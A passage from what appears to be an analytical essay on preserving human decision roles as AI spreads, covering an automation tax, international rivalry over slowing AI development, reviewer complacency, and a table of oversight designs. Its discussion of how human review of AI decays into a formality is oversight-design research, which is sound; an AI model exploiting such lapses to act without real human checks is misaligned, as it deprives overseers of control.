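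The model makes some strong assumptions, including that dismissed workers don't quickly find jobs that pay as well. If they did, there would be no loss for firms to ignore and no reason for the tax. The model also concerns jobs, whether or not the people in them decide anything, so a firm could avoid the tax by keeping staff who only click "approve".

The incentives may also be different when a firm drops human reviewers. The people who suffer most are the claimants or applicants whom a reviewer would have helped, and they may not be the firm's customers. Two competing firms could then both be better off without reviewers, and neither would want a rule requiring both to keep them. The case for such a rule would rest on protecting outsiders, as it does for pollution.

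### Rivalry across borders

Governments can be caught in the same trap as the firms. Suppose firm A's country adopts the tax and firm B's doesn't. A keeps its people and earns 8, while B automates and earns 11. A's government may then repeal the tax, and both firms end up earning 9.

A country with a large market can apply its rules to everyone who sells there. The EU does this with the AI Act, and since 2026 it has charged importers of steel and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. But an import charge doesn't apply to goods sold elsewhere, and it can't stop a rival country from removing people from its army's decisions.

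The reaction to Amodei's essay shows how strong this rivalry is. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

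Companies face this pressure too. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google had released four models since mid-October. Another blogger, Zvi, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by trying to lead the race so that others will copy its safety practices, Anthropic also pushes them to race.

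### Objections

Human roles may survive only as ceremony. A British bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and refusing it now would cause a constitutional crisis. Better AI could push other roles in the same direction. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 paper by Bastani and Cachon, who found that motivating effective oversight becomes prohibitively expensive as AI grows more reliable. A reviewer who has found one error in 10,000 files has little reason to read the next file carefully. Planting errors in the files gives her a reason, and if she misses them, her employer can see that the role has become a formality.

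People in decisive roles may also make worse decisions than the AI would. Suppose an AI reading 10,000 scans misses 20 cancers and doctors with the final say miss 30. Reserving that task for doctors would leave ten more patients undiagnosed. By the break-even rule, the hospital should let the AI decide. It could still reserve other decisions for people, such as how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found. That question has no correct answer that the AI could be better at finding, and leaving it to people loses little accuracy.

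Cost is a weaker objection in the benefits example. If a reviewer costs €50,000 a year and works 250 days, reviewing everything costs about 83 cents per decision, and reviewing only the selected 1% costs about 13 cents when averaged over all decisions. An office might reasonably pay that to protect a family's income, but not to check the spelling of addresses.

Reserved roles can also protect people who already have jobs or market power. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, so attendants have guaranteed work but nothing important to decide. A profession could use "human oversight" in the same way to keep out cheaper competitors. The four requirements help expose this, because anyone defending a role has to name the outcome its holder could change.

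Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, applies the objection to AI companies themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks regulating leading developers would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers who can't afford as many lawyers. He also says Amodei never explains who would control the officials with power to stop a model. A rule that covers only the most advanced models would spare most small companies, at least until they caught up. His point about officials is harder to answer, because a regulator that can extend a waiting period indefinitely also holds a decisive role. A company should be able to challenge the extension in court, and the regulator should have to publish its reasons.

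### Tested and untested designs

| Design | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved offices | Long established in courts and parliaments | Mostly from before officeholders had AI advisers |
| Selective approval | In use at Dayos and other companies | Companies' own accounts, without rates of missed errors |
| Goals and limits in advance | In use, with Ant International's method still on trial | Testers can check that a block works, but not that the limit is wise |
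| Reversible delegation | Partly in use, for instance when pilots fly by hand | Some on individual skills, little on whether a whole office could take work back |
| Slower AI development | Voluntary at Anthropic, with a 60- to 90-day wait only proposed | Too recent to show an effect |
| Tax on automation | Proposed by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | A mathematical model |

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives some indirect support for selective approval, because testers became less likely to refuse the commands as they received more requests. But the experiment did not compare a short, well-chosen list of requests with a long one.

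A benefits department could make that comparison in a few months. It would randomly assign some teams to review every case for two minutes and others to review a selected 1% of cases for thirty minutes each. Before the 1% was selected, it would plant the same wrongful refusals in both sets of cases. An error that never reached a reviewer would count as a miss, so the result would measure how well cases were selected as well as how well people reviewed them.
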